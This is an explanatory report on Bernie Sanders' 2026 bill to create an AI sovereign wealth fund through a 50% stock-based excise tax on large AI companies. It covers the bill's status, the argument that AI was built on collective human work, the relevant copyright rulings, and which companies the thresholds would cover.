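# Bernie Sanders' bill for a 50% public stake in AI companies

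## What the bill proposes and where it stands

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (S. 4825) in the United States Senate on 18 June 2026. The bill would make large artificial intelligence companies pay a tax in their own newly issued shares, instead of cash, until the federal government owned half of each company. The shares would go into a new trust fund at the Treasury, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund (the Fund). The Independent Commission for Democratic AI (the Commission), made up of seven presidential appointees, would manage the Fund and vote its shares. Each year Congress could spend up to 5% of the Fund's value on direct payments to Americans and on services such as health care, education and housing. The bill has not become law, and it had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it.

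The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI business. A company that also did other things, as most big technology firms do, would have to split off its AI business. Sanders justifies the plan by arguing that AI was built on humanity's collective work, and he estimates that the Fund would start out worth about $7 trillion, enough for roughly $1,000 a person each year. Under the U.S. Senate's text of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a company that later issued more shares, even as pay for its own staff, would owe tax on those shares too. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, was therefore not quite right to call it "a one-time 50% tax", a phrase most news reports repeated.

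### Shares, excise taxes and sovereign wealth funds

A share is a unit of ownership in a company, so someone who holds 10 of a company's 1,000 shares owns 1% of it. Shareholders vote, mostly to elect the board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and approves large decisions such as a merger. One share usually carries one vote, but many technology companies have given their founders a special class of shares with ten or more votes each, which can let a person control a company while owning a small part of it. To account for this, the bill would require each company to hand over shares of every class in proportion, including the high-vote ones.

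A shareholder also gets a portion of any company dividend, which is cash that a company pays out to its owners. The directors decide whether to pay one, and a young company that is losing money, or putting all it has into new computers, seldom does. Sanders' office also uses the word "dividend" for the yearly payment that the government would send to people out of the Fund. The two kinds of dividend need not rise or fall together, because the bill's 5% is calculated on the value of a company's shares, which can rise for a decade while the company pays its shareholders nothing.

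Most investors in such companies want that rise in value, and they collect it by selling their shares. Anyone can sell shares of a listed company on a stock exchange within seconds, but selling shares of a private company is slower and often needs the company's consent. The Fund would be an unusual owner because none of its payouts could "require the sale" of shares, though the U.S. Senate text contains no outright ban on selling them. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* reported that the Fund would not be allowed to sell its shares, which is a stronger restriction than the one in the text.

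An excise tax is a tax on a particular product, activity or transaction, such as the US taxes on gasoline, cigarettes and airline tickets. A corporation owes income tax only when it makes a profit, but it would owe Sanders' excise tax for doing AI business above a certain size, even if it lost money. Several of the most valuable AI companies were losing money when he wrote the bill, so a tax on their profits would have brought in little. In *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the Senate speech that announced the plan, Sanders (2026) said that he was going after something "far more valuable" than profits, namely the stock. Taxpayers pay excise taxes in money, but companies would pay this one in stock, and one of the main legal doubts about the bill is whether Congress can demand half of a company by calling it a tax.

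A sovereign wealth fund is a pool of investments that a government owns for public purposes. Oil paid for the best-known ones. Norway's, the largest in the world, is worth more than $2 trillion, and Alaska's has sent residents a yearly check for decades. *Make AI work for ordinary people* (Munis, 2026) notes that Texas and New Mexico have used theirs mainly for education. A four-page summary of the bill, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, counts 100 major funds in 67 countries, worth over $15 trillion in total, and six American state funds worth about $300 billion. If Sanders' estimate is right, his Fund would be more than three times the size of Norway's on its first day.

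Governments normally buy the investments in such a fund with a surplus from oil or trade, but Sanders' Fund would start with no money and buy nothing. "We're not buying it. We're getting it," he told reporters, according to Munis. The Fund would legally be a Treasury trust fund, an account whose contents Congress reserves for stated purposes. Before any American received a public payment, Congress would have to pass an appropriation, a law that allows the government to spend money. In a press release, his office described a "guarantee" that AI's economic benefits would improve everyone's lives, but the bill only authorizes later Congresses to spend the money and does not require them to.

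### The setting in 2026

Sanders made his proposal when AI companies were valued very highly. The Associated Press (2026) reported in June that investors had recently valued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at $965 billion. Its competitors were also heading towards $1 trillion. Such valuations are estimates that apply the price the latest investors paid for a few shares to all of a company's shares, and nobody knows whether the whole company would sell for that much. The $7 trillion figure for the Fund is based on these valuations.

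Spending has grown along with the valuations. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft put roughly $420 billion into AI infrastructure in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), a briefing published on 28 August by Congress's research staff. It puts worldwide AI investment in 2026 at more than $1 trillion. Eight technology companies with large AI activities, including Nvidia, Apple and Microsoft, made up more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. The briefing compares the boom to the British railway mania of the 1840s and the dot-com years, when many people were ruined because they invested too early in technologies that did change the world. The comparison is worrying for the proposed fund because it would hold only AI shares.

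OpenAI and Anthropic were both still private in June. By early October their stock market listings were drawing near, as *Silicon Valley Socialism*, a blog essay against public stakes in AI companies, noted (Cameron, 2026). Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October, according to a Fortune article that month on its share structure. Listings would change the bill's effects in at least two ways. First, the Treasury could value the Fund's shares at their market price, whereas for a private company it would have to rely on the most recent transaction, an appraisal or some other estimate. Second, once pension funds and small savers hold a company's shares, a tax that halves every owner's percentage falls on them as well as on the founders and early backers whom Sanders has in mind when he talks about oligarchs.

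By the end of July, sixteen Nobel laureates had warned that AI could displace workers, a warning that Schena (2026) linked to Sanders' plan in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*. In a 2025 poll by the Harvard Kennedy School's Institute of Politics, cited by the Associated Press, about 70% of college students saw AI as a threat to their job prospects. But as of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service found no evidence of widespread labor market disruption attributable to AI. Sanders is therefore legislating on a forecast. That is not an objection in itself, since a public stake would be much harder to obtain after the wealth had been made and distributed, but his speeches tend to blur the distinction between predicted effects and current ones.

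Political conditions favored at least raising the subject. Residents in many places were fighting new data centers over electricity and water use, and candidates in the November 2026 midterms had begun to campaign on AI. When the Associated Press asked Sanders whether he would make AI ownership part of his message on the campaign trail, he said, "Absolutely."

### From the March bill to the June bill

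Sanders had already proposed a blunter measure with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat from New York. Their bill, which his office presented on 25 March 2026 in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, would ban building or upgrading AI data centers, the large computer facilities used to train and run AI models, until Congress passed certain safeguards. According to the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), one condition for lifting the ban is a law ensuring that the economic gains from AI benefit workers. The wealth fund bill looks like an attempt at such a law, although its text doesn't mention the moratorium.

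Sanders made the new plan public on Monday, 1 June 2026, with an opinion article in The New York Times and a speech on the Senate floor. Fortune (2026) reported that he also posted a video about it late that day. The plan already included a 50% tax, payable in stock, and a fund to hold the stock, but it lacked many other details. Roll Call noted that the article did not specify how large a company had to be before it owed the tax, or who would govern the government's shares. In the speech, Sanders promised to introduce the bill "in the coming weeks".

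During those weeks, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked Sanders for a meeting, and the two talked for nearly an hour. Altman agreed that the public should have equity in AI companies but said he could not support a 50% stake. On 17 June, Sanders gave an interview to the Associated Press, which had been the first news outlet to see a summary of the bill.

The next day, Thursday 18 June, he introduced the bill, released its text and took questions from reporters by telephone. The text added details missing from the article, the $200 million threshold and the seven-member Commission. It also dropped, or at least softened, Sanders' promise in the speech that the government would have "an equal representation on each company's board". Under the bill, the Commission would put as many people on each board as its shares entitled it to elect, which could be fewer than half.

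GovInfo, the federal government's publishing site, lists the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) as S. 4825 of the 119th Congress, introduced on 18 June. The Senate referred it that day to the Committee on Finance, which handles tax legislation. The first news reports do not give the bill's number because the copy Sanders' office released left it blank.

### Status as of December 2026

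The bill appears not to have advanced since it was referred to committee. In June, Sanders told reporters that he was discussing it with other senators, but he did not name any allies. In mid-August, BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), a two-month-old entry on a commercial bill-tracking service, still showed one sponsor and no action after the referral. At the end of August, the Congressional Research Service described the bill as a proposal. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign of a hearing, a committee vote or a House version. The bill may have gained cosponsors since the summer, because senators can sign on at any time, but a committee vote on a 50% public stake in AI companies would very likely have been noticed.

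The lack of a House version matters more for this bill than for most because the Constitution requires bills for raising revenue to begin in the House of Representatives. A tax that starts in the Senate therefore needs a House bill, either a companion or another revenue measure that the Senate can amend. The data center moratorium does have a House companion, which Ocasio-Cortez introduced on 24 June, three months after the moratorium was announced and six days after Sanders introduced the wealth fund bill (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Neither chamber had acted on the moratorium by Steptoe's update of 3 August.

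Republicans control both chambers of the 119th Congress, so their committee chairs decide which bills get a hearing. On the day Sanders introduced the bill, Roll Call and Munis judged it unlikely to become law, and nothing since then gives reason to doubt them. President Donald Trump has said he is interested in public stakes in AI companies, but Sanders had not spoken to the White House about his plan.

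S. 4825 also has little time left. It will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the 119th Congress ends at noon on 3 January 2027. To revive it, Sanders, whose term runs until January 2031, would have to introduce it again under a new number, and a committee would again need to take it up. He could change the text when he reintroduced it. In June he described the bill to the Associated Press as "the best that we could do at the moment".

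## The argument that AI was built on everyone's work

Sanders made the moral case for his plan in the Senate speech of 1 June. He wrote a shorter version into the bill as its first four findings, the statements of Congress's reasons that come before the operative text. He did not set it out as a formal argument, but it has four steps:

1. AI gets its value from humanity's accumulated work, from books and scientific research to tweets and Reddit comments.
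2. AI companies took that work without permission, acknowledgement or payment.
3. When a public resource generates wealth, the public should share in it.
4. The public should therefore own half of the companies.

Sanders' wording varied. In the speech, he said that the wealthiest people in the world had stolen the creative work of "many millions of people", and that the time had come "to reclaim what was stolen from us". He wrote in The New York Times (2026) the same day that the work had "essentially been stolen". He kept "essentially" in the bill, but raised the number of victims to hundreds of millions. A change with larger consequences is that in the speech, companies were building AI "on a public resource", by which he meant human knowledge, whereas in the U.S. Senate text, AI itself "is a public resource". The version in the speech is easier to defend, because a ship built of timber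 from a public forest does not become a public ship, although its builder may owe the public something for the timber.

### How much of AI's value comes from the data

A language model starts out as random numbers. Its developers feed it trillions of words, have it predict each next word, and keep adjusting the numbers until the predictions are good. Without human writing there would be nothing to predict, and the people who build these systems agree. Sanders quoted Altman as saying that models learned from our "collective experience, knowledge" and the "learnings of humanity". Even hostile replies tend not to dispute this. *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI*, published by the libertarian magazine Reason on 2 June, does not dispute his account of how companies made AI.

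Two law professors, Jeremy Bearer-Friend of George Washington University and Sarah Polcz of the University of California, Davis, had already proposed a tax payable in AI companies' shares. In *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (2026), they described Sanders' bill as taking up their framework. They defended the bill in the essay *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, arguing that the public is entitled to co-own the companies because without "troves of our data, the models are worthless".

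AI models would probably be worthless without the data they were trained on, but that does not tell us how much of their value comes from the data. They would be just as worthless without chips, electricity or engineers. If we credit each of these inputs with all the value that would be lost without it, the credits add up to several times what the company is worth. Economists have a standard method for dividing the value of a joint product, the Shapley value, which averages what each contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could have joined. When all of them are indispensable, each gets an equal share. If we count two contributors, the public and the company, each gets half, which matches Sanders' figure. But if we count data, chips, engineering and capital separately, the data get a quarter, and the method doesn't determine which way to count.

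*Sharing the Algorithm*, the longer article by professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz, gives some evidence of how much the data contributes. It rates the amount and quality of training data as no less important than computing power. It cites a study of Norwegian language models in which adding copyrighted works to public domain training data improved performance. It also notes that GPT-3, whose training data OpenAI disclosed, does worse on tests than GPT-4, Gemini and Claude, whose developers disclosed much less. This comparison is weak because GPT-3 is years older and much smaller, and would do worse whatever data the others were trained on. The Norwegian result is better evidence, but it shows only that copyrighted text helps.

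The data may also matter less than Sanders suggests. Many universities and small companies have collected the open web, yet only a handful of companies are worth close to a trillion dollars. Their advantage is mostly their chips, their engineers and the money to pay for both. Developers also now rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on tasks with checkable answers, such as math and programming problems, and improves by trial and error. The model still needs to learn from human text first, but a growing part of its skill comes from practice that the company designed and paid for.

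Sanders' defenders can answer that prices reflect bargaining power as well as contribution. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, gets paid because it can refuse to sell to a company that doesn't pay. The people who wrote the web couldn't refuse, since most didn't know anyone was copying their words. That the money went to chips and engineers is therefore poor evidence that writers contributed little. I think this is a good reply to anyone who measures contribution by market prices alone, but it leaves the size of the writers' share unknown.

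### What the courts have decided

Whether the companies stole anything is partly a legal question, and American courts had not settled it by 5 November 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026). Copying a protected work without permission normally infringes its copyright, but US law excuses "fair use". Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original.

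Two federal judges in California applied this test to language models in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use because it turned them into something very different, but that fair use did not cover Anthropic's permanent library of pirated copies. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had brought too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. He added that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* points out that both decisions depended on the evidence in the particular case. A month earlier, the US Copyright Office had concluded that some kinds of training may qualify as fair use and others may not.

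Anthropic then settled with the authors for $1.5 billion, a record for a copyright case. The settlement covers about half a million books, or roughly $3,000 a book. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) dates its approval to July 2026. Anthropic was paying for the pirated copies, since Alsup had already ruled in its favor on the training.

The first appeals court to rule on AI training sided with the copyright owner. Ross Intelligence, a startup that closed in 2021, had trained a legal search tool on material derived from the headnotes in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Headnotes briefly summarize the points of law in a court decision. On 29 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that copyright protected 2,243 of these headnotes and that Ross had not made fair use of them in building a competitor to Westlaw (Brinsa, 2026,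 *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*). The trial judge had reasoned in 2025 that harm to "a potential market for AI training data is enough" to count against Ross (quoted in Ballard Spahr, 2025).

Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Mills reads it as denying fair use wherever a market for licensing training data exists or is emerging, which would threaten every major developer. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, takes a similar view in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes the decision as a disservice to fair use. But Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed they were not deciding a generative AI case, so Mills' reading is probably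 too broad.

"Stolen" is a stronger word than any of these rulings supports. Copyright infringement is a different wrong from theft, and in *Dowling v. United States* (1985) the Supreme Court refused to treat bootleg Elvis Presley records as stolen property, partly because an infringer does not deprive the owner of the work. Sanders' charge fits the pirated books best and the tweets, Facebook posts and Reddit comments on his list worst, because users of those platforms often agreed to terms that let the platforms reuse what they wrote. Reddit has sold Google and OpenAI access to its users' comments, so those companies had permission and paid, although the commenters got nothing.

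Bearer-Friend and Polcz do not think the terms of service settle the matter. In their 2025 article, they argue that economic justice here requires thinking outside "the copyright and contractual boxes", because ordinary users supplied so much of the training material. Half of the training text for PaLM, a Google model from 2022, came from conversations on social media. They make a serious argument about fairness, but in doing so they give up the claim that the companies broke the law.

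### Whether knowledge is like oil

Sanders called human knowledge a public resource "far more valuable than oil", and the funds he admires in Norway and Alaska grew out of oil revenue. Oil differs from knowledge in two ways that matter to his argument. Burning oil uses it up, so a government that lets a company pump it has a reason to save part of the proceeds for later citizens, but training a model on a novel doesn't use up the novel. The governments of Norway and Alaska also had legal rights over the oil before anyone drilled for it, whereas nobody owns knowledge as such. Copyright covers only an author's expression, and only for a limited time. Anyone can use facts, ideas and methods, even for profit, without owing the public anything, as engineers do with calculus.

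The 17th-century English philosopher John Locke held that a person may take things from the common stock by working on them if "enough, and as good" remains for others. Training AI seems to pass that test easily, since all the knowledge remains. Knowledge also differs from radio frequencies, which governments charge companies to use. Use does not deplete frequencies as it does oil, but two stations cannot broadcast on the same frequency in the same place, while any number of companies can learn from the same encyclopedia.

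The best answer on Sanders' side is that training can reduce a writer's income even if it leaves the writing intact. A translator whose published work helped to train a model may lose customers to that model, whereas no one lost customers because an engineer learned calculus. Chhabria raised this kind of harm in the Meta case, worrying that a flood of machine-made books could crowd out human ones. The argument separates AI from most earlier uses of common knowledge. But it also supports a narrower remedy than Sanders', because translators and illustrators would bear far more of this harm than the average American, and equal payments to everyone would compensate them poorly.

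Reason offers a different objection, that the public already shares in the gains from AI. The article cites a Fidelity report that the average balance in a 401(k), the most common kind of workplace retirement account, rose 11% in the year to early 2026. It also cites better detection of breast cancer and software that helps young children learn languages. The retirement figure is weak evidence, because workers' own contributions and the rest of the stock market also raised those balances, and many Americans have no such account. The point about useful products is stronger, since people who use a cheap and capable tool get some of its value without owning any shares. Sanders could accept all of this and still object that the remaining gains go to shareholders.

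### Repaying authors or paying everyone

Sanders describes the same material as both stolen and a public resource, and the two descriptions are in tension. If the companies stole the work, it belonged to particular people, who should get it back or be paid for it. If the work was a common resource, the companies needed nobody's permission to use it, and any duty to share the proceeds is owed to everyone.

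Under copyright law, an author owns the sentences in a physics textbook, but no one owns the physics. A model learns both, so Sanders could consistently argue that AI companies took the sentences from their authors and also built on a common inheritance of physics. He would then need a remedy for each, and the bill provides one only for the use of the common inheritance. It doesn't pay authors, and a company that had already compensated them would get no credit against the tax.

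Legal theorists call repaying a victim corrective justice, and sharing resources fairly across a whole society distributive justice. The two lead to different results in several cases:

| Case | If the companies stole the work | If knowledge is a common inheritance | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novelist in Nigeria whose books a US company copied | The company owes her repayment | She has the same claim as anyone else | She gets nothing |
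| An American who has published nothing | No claim | The same claim as anyone else | Could receive a public payment |
| A large chipmaker that has trained no model | Owes nothing, or very little | Owes what other users of common knowledge owe | Owes half of its shares |
| A large AI developer that paid for all its training data | Owes nothing more | Still owes a share | Owes half of its shares |

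The Nigerian novelist is the hardest case for Sanders, because she loses on either theory. His fourth finding is that AI's wealth "must benefit humanity", but the bill provides for payments to "the American people" and for living standards in the United States. A defender can say that Congress answers to American voters and that other countries can tax AI companies too, but most of the companies are American, and foreigners would help pay for the Fund. Bearer-Friend and Polcz see an advantage in issuing new shares because it would dilute foreign investors, such as a Saudi sovereign wealth fund, that the US otherwise finds hard to tax. An argument based on federal spending would better explain the preference for Americans, since US taxpayers financed much of the research behind computing and the internet. Sanders did not make that argument in his speech.

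To include Americans who have published nothing, the professors also count "our conversations, our faces, our voices" as contributions, and argue that people have equal claims on such features of personhood. This covers nearly every adult who has used the internet, though their contributions are still very unequal. It does not cover newborns, whose claim can rest only on inheritance.

Although the bill's findings accuse "oligarchs" of theft, a company's tax depends on its role in the AI industry, not on whether it took anyone's work. The bill covers makers of semiconductors for AI data centers, and it covers model developers based on how much computing power they used in training.

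Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that repaying each contributor is impossible because no registry connects billions of web pages and posts to their authors, let alone to the heirs of authors who have died. They also argue that licensing fees would favor the richest companies if set too high and pay creators almost nothing if set too low. They cite a US levy on digital recording equipment that now brings in less than $1 million a year. They conclude that the compensation should be spread across society because the harm was. American courts sometimes do something similar in class actions by giving money to a related charity when they cannot find the victims.

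This argument works reasonably well for anonymous forum comments but less well for books, because the Anthropic settlement showed that lawyers can list half a million titles and pay for each one. Under the bill, an author on that list would receive the same public payment as someone who had never written anything. But the bill would not stop her from suing, so Sanders could reply that the courts should repay identifiable authors while the Fund pays everyone else.

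### The older argument from inheritance

If compensation alone cannot justify the public stake, the argument depends mostly on the claim that knowledge is a common inheritance. That claim has a long history. Thomas Paine, the pamphleteer of the American Revolution, argued in *Agrarian Justice* (1797) that the earth in its natural state belonged to everyone. In his view, a farmer owned the improvements he made to his land but owed the community rent for the land itself. Paine wanted to collect this rent through a tax on inheritances and use it to pay every person a sum at 21 and a yearly pension from 50. Rich and poor alike would receive the money because he considered it a right, not charity. He extended the reasoning to other kinds of wealth because he believed nobody could accumulate much of it without society's help.

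Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, applied the idea to knowledge. In his 2000 essay *UBI and the Flat Tax*, he compared incomes in rich and poor countries and attributed most of the gap to what he called social capital, which includes institutions and technical knowledge inherited from earlier generations, rather than to how hard people work. He estimated that social capital accounts for about 90% of income in rich societies, and he thought this justified a high flat tax to fund a basic income. In a 2023 article that Bearer-Friend and Polcz cite, the legal scholar Hilary Escajeda described accumulated knowledge as a "cognitive inheritance" in which everyone is entitled to share.

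Some critics reject the argument's premise that knowledge can be collective. The Ayn Rand Institute's podcast *From Sanders to the Trump White House* (2026), recorded two days before Sanders introduced the bill, discussed whether "collective knowledge" exists. Followers of Rand, the novelist who defended radical individualism, generally hold that only individuals think and discover, so credit for a discovery belongs to whoever made it. But most of the people whose discoveries went into AI are dead, and today's shareholders did not make those discoveries. This view therefore gives shareholders no special claim to the part of AI's value that came from earlier discoverers such as Newton.

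A more damaging objection is that if inherited knowledge gives society a claim on wealth, the claim applies to drug companies, banks and film studios as well as to AI companies. Simon accepted this and proposed a tax on all incomes. Sanders needs a reason to single out one industry, and the best one is that AI companies use this knowledge to sell products that can replace the people who contributed to it. That reason is only as strong as the forecast that AI will displace many workers. If the forecast is wrong, an ordinary tax on profits or large fortunes would fit the philosophical argument better than a special tax on AI.

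### Why half

This argument doesn't lead to a figure of 50%, which looks far too high as compensation. Half of Anthropic at its June valuation of $965 billion would be worth more than 300 times what the company paid to settle the authors' claims. Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest that similar claims by website owners against the whole industry could reach hundreds of billions of dollars or even exceed a trillion, a fraction of the $7 trillion that Sanders expects the Fund to hold. Their estimate is also generous, because it applies a settlement over pirated books to web pages that were free to read. In addition, US law restricts the largest damages to works whose owners registered them promptly.

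Clearview AI built a facial recognition service from photographs it had collected online without asking. In March 2025, a federal judge approved a settlement that gave the people affected a 23% stake in the company. The case shows that a court will accept equity as compensation for scraped data, but the percentage came from negotiations with a small company that had little cash, so it is a poor guide to what OpenAI or Google would owe.

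The inheritance argument does not establish a specific percentage either. Paine proposed taking a tenth of most estates, while Simon's estimate would in principle justify taking nine-tenths of income. Sanders' 50% falls between these figures, as do most other percentages.

Sanders defends the 50% figure for the power it would give the government. In the speech, he said he wanted the government to be able "to block decisions that hurt the public". When an interviewer asked how much a $1,000 check would help people if AI changed the economy permanently, he answered that equal representation on the companies' boards was "the more important point", according to NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*. Half of the votes is the smallest share that lets an owner block a proposal requiring a majority when all the other shareholders support it.

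That is a reason to choose 50% over 30%, but it doesn't depend on who wrote the training data, and it would apply equally to a dangerous technology that its inventors had built from nothing. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who care about both compensation and public influence, did not envision a controlling stake in their original proposal. They wanted a rate high enough to give the public a voice and compensate workers and creators, but low enough not to drive away private investment. They acknowledged that no single rate would be best for all these aims.

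## Which companies would be covered and how they would be split up

Sanders usually talks about a few giant AI companies and the billionaires who own them, and his office described the targets as the largest AI companies "in our country". The bill's text applies to "any corporation or partnership" with enough AI business, and doesn't require it to be in the United States. The threshold is low enough to include many companies that few people would call AI giants.

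The U.S. Senate text covers companies whose combined gross receipts from AI data centers, AI computing infrastructure, AI services and advanced robotics exceed $200 million in a calendar year. Gross receipts are what customers pay before the company subtracts its costs. The count starts with tax years that begin in 2026.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) describes gross receipts as money earned from all sources, but only receipts from AI businesses count. A supermarket chain with $50 billion in sales and $100 million from AI would owe nothing.

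A single year above the $200 million threshold seems to be enough for a company to be covered, since the bill doesn't average over several years. The bill borrows some accounting rules from the *Internal Revenue Code*, including one that scales short tax years up to a full year, so a new company that took in $60 million in a three-month first tax year would count as having $240 million. It leaves out the adjacent inflation adjustment, so the threshold would shrink in real terms every year.

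The bill counts affiliated firms as one company. It takes this rule from a tax code section on a hiring credit, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Special rules* (2000), which treats corporations as one group when a parent owns more than 50% of them, rather than the 80% required by the general definition it adapts. Partnerships and other businesses under common control also count together. A company could not stay under the $200 million threshold for AI receipts by putting its chips, cloud services and robots into three subsidiaries with $90 million each, because the group would have $270 million. Even a subsidiary with $5 million in AI receipts would be covered if its group had more than $200 million. But Microsoft and OpenAI would count separately, because Microsoft owns well under half of OpenAI.

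### The four kinds of AI business

The bill defines an AI data center as a site, or several connected sites under one owner or operator, where someone develops or runs AI models "at scale", but it does not define "at scale". A site also qualifies, whatever its computers do, if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or server racks that get at least 20 kilowatts each. For example, a large bitcoin mine with liquid cooling would qualify.

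Twenty megawatts is small by current standards. The research institute Epoch AI puts one of the largest sites, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1.1 gigawatts, or 55 times as much. That site has the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, so a 20-megawatt site of the same design would be equivalent to about 13,000.

AI computing infrastructure means chips, and products that contain chips, that "will be used" in an AI data center or to train or run models at scale. Computers, networking equipment and data storage all count. The definition depends on how the customer uses the product, which the seller may not know. For example, a company that makes disk drives may sell the same drive to an AI developer and a hospital, often through a distributor. Businesses would have to report large AI purchases to the Internal Revenue Service. These reports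 would help the Treasury find the sellers, but only after the sale.

Advanced robotics covers machines that use AI to work at least partly without direct human control "for commercial or industrial applications". Warehouse robots and driverless taxis fit this definition. A home robot vacuum and a surgical robot whose every movement a surgeon controls probably do not. The definition sets no minimum level of AI, so a sorting arm with a simple image-recognition program would count, as would a humanoid robot.

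"AI services" means developing, distributing or selling a model that took at least 10²⁵ operations to train. Only this one of the four definitions depends on how powerful the AI is.

All four categories are broader than they look, because a business qualifies if it engages in "activities related to" any of them. That could include companies that build data centers, and perhaps power companies that supply them. The Treasury could, and probably would have to, narrow the phrase by regulation.

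### What 10²⁵ operations means

An operation here is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, and 10²⁵ is ten trillion trillion. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, calculates that 16 H100 chips take about a week to do 10²² operations, so 10²⁵ would take 16,000 of them about a week.

The threshold was high when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the threshold. In a count through about mid-2025, it found 33 public models at or above the threshold and 22 more that it could not rule out. They came from the well-known American developers but also from ByteDance in China, Mistral in France and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Many of the training figures are rough because developers often keep them secret. Epoch AI's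 estimates based on models' test scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

The largest training runs have since grown far beyond the threshold. Epoch AI lists the run for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 50 times the threshold. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could repeat GPT-4's training 23 times a month. The current flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI almost certainly all exceed the threshold.

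Some good models are trained with less computation than the threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, under a third of the threshold, and the draft treaty describes the model as near the state of the art in August 2025. A developer that used rented computers and sold only such models might earn far more than $200 million without providing any "AI services" as the bill defines them.

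The Treasury would adjust the threshold every year, in coordination with the Commerce Department. (Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, says Commerce would make the adjustment.) The adjustment is meant to account for better training methods, keeping the threshold equivalent to 10²⁵ operations at the time of enactment. If a new method gets the same result from half the computing, the threshold should presumably halve. It would therefore tend to fall, and models like DeepSeek-V3 could then exceed it.

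The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold to identify models that may pose "systemic risks". Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) warned that regulators using fixed thresholds would have to cover many more models over time or raise the thresholds. It projected about 30 models above 10²⁶, ten times Sanders' threshold, by the start of 2027. A low threshold makes it harder for a regulator to focus on a few dangerous systems, but it may be what the drafters want in a tax meant to spread ownership widely. It still fits poorly with the bill's description of its targets as "systemically important".

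### Seven test cases

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion in December 2025, roughly 100 times the threshold. Most other well-known companies are also far from the threshold, so in the hard cases, coverage depends on what a company does.

| Company | AI business | Size | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Develops and sells large models | Already about $20 billion a year in December 2025 | Yes |
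| Anthropic | Develops and sells large models | Already $14 billion a year in February 2026 | Yes |
| Nvidia | Designs chips for AI data centers | $51 billion of data center sales in one quarter of 2025 | Yes |
| Digital Realty | Rents out data center space | $5.6 billion in total revenue in 2024 | Yes, if about 4% of that comes from qualifying sites |
| Cursor, when it was still independent | Sold a coding tool built mainly on other companies' models | $1 billion a year in November 2025 | Unclear |
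| Symbotic | Makes warehouse robots | About $1.8 billion in fiscal 2024 | Yes |
| TSMC | Manufactures chips in Taiwan for Nvidia and others | About $13 billion from AI chips in 2024 | Yes on the wording, probably not in practice |

The definition covers owners as well as operators, and buildings with one tenant or many. It also includes some investment activities that tax law does not normally treat as a business. A landlord such as Digital Realty therefore could not easily avoid coverage by arguing that it only collects rent.

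It is harder to tell whether the bill would cover a reseller such as Cursor. Cursor's customers paid for a program that sent their requests to models on someone else's computers, and they never received a model. It is unclear whether that counts as "distribution, or sale" of a model. OpenAI also mostly sells access, but it would qualify anyway as a developer. If reselling access counts, the tax would apply to a large part of the software industry, since so many programs now include a chatbot.

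The bill's wording could cover TSMC, but it appears to be intended for American companies. US tax law uses "corporation" for both foreign and domestic companies, and TSMC makes chips that will certainly end up in AI data centers. But the four-page U.S. Senate summary refers to "the largest AI companies in America", and the bill has special rules to stop American companies from moving abroad, which would be largely pointless if foreign companies already owed the tax. Washington also has no obvious way to make a Taiwanese company issue shares under Taiwanese law. It has power over TSMC's American subsidiary, which makes chips in Arizona. Since the bill counts the whole group's receipts, that subsidiary could owe half of its own shares even if the Treasury didn't tax the parent.

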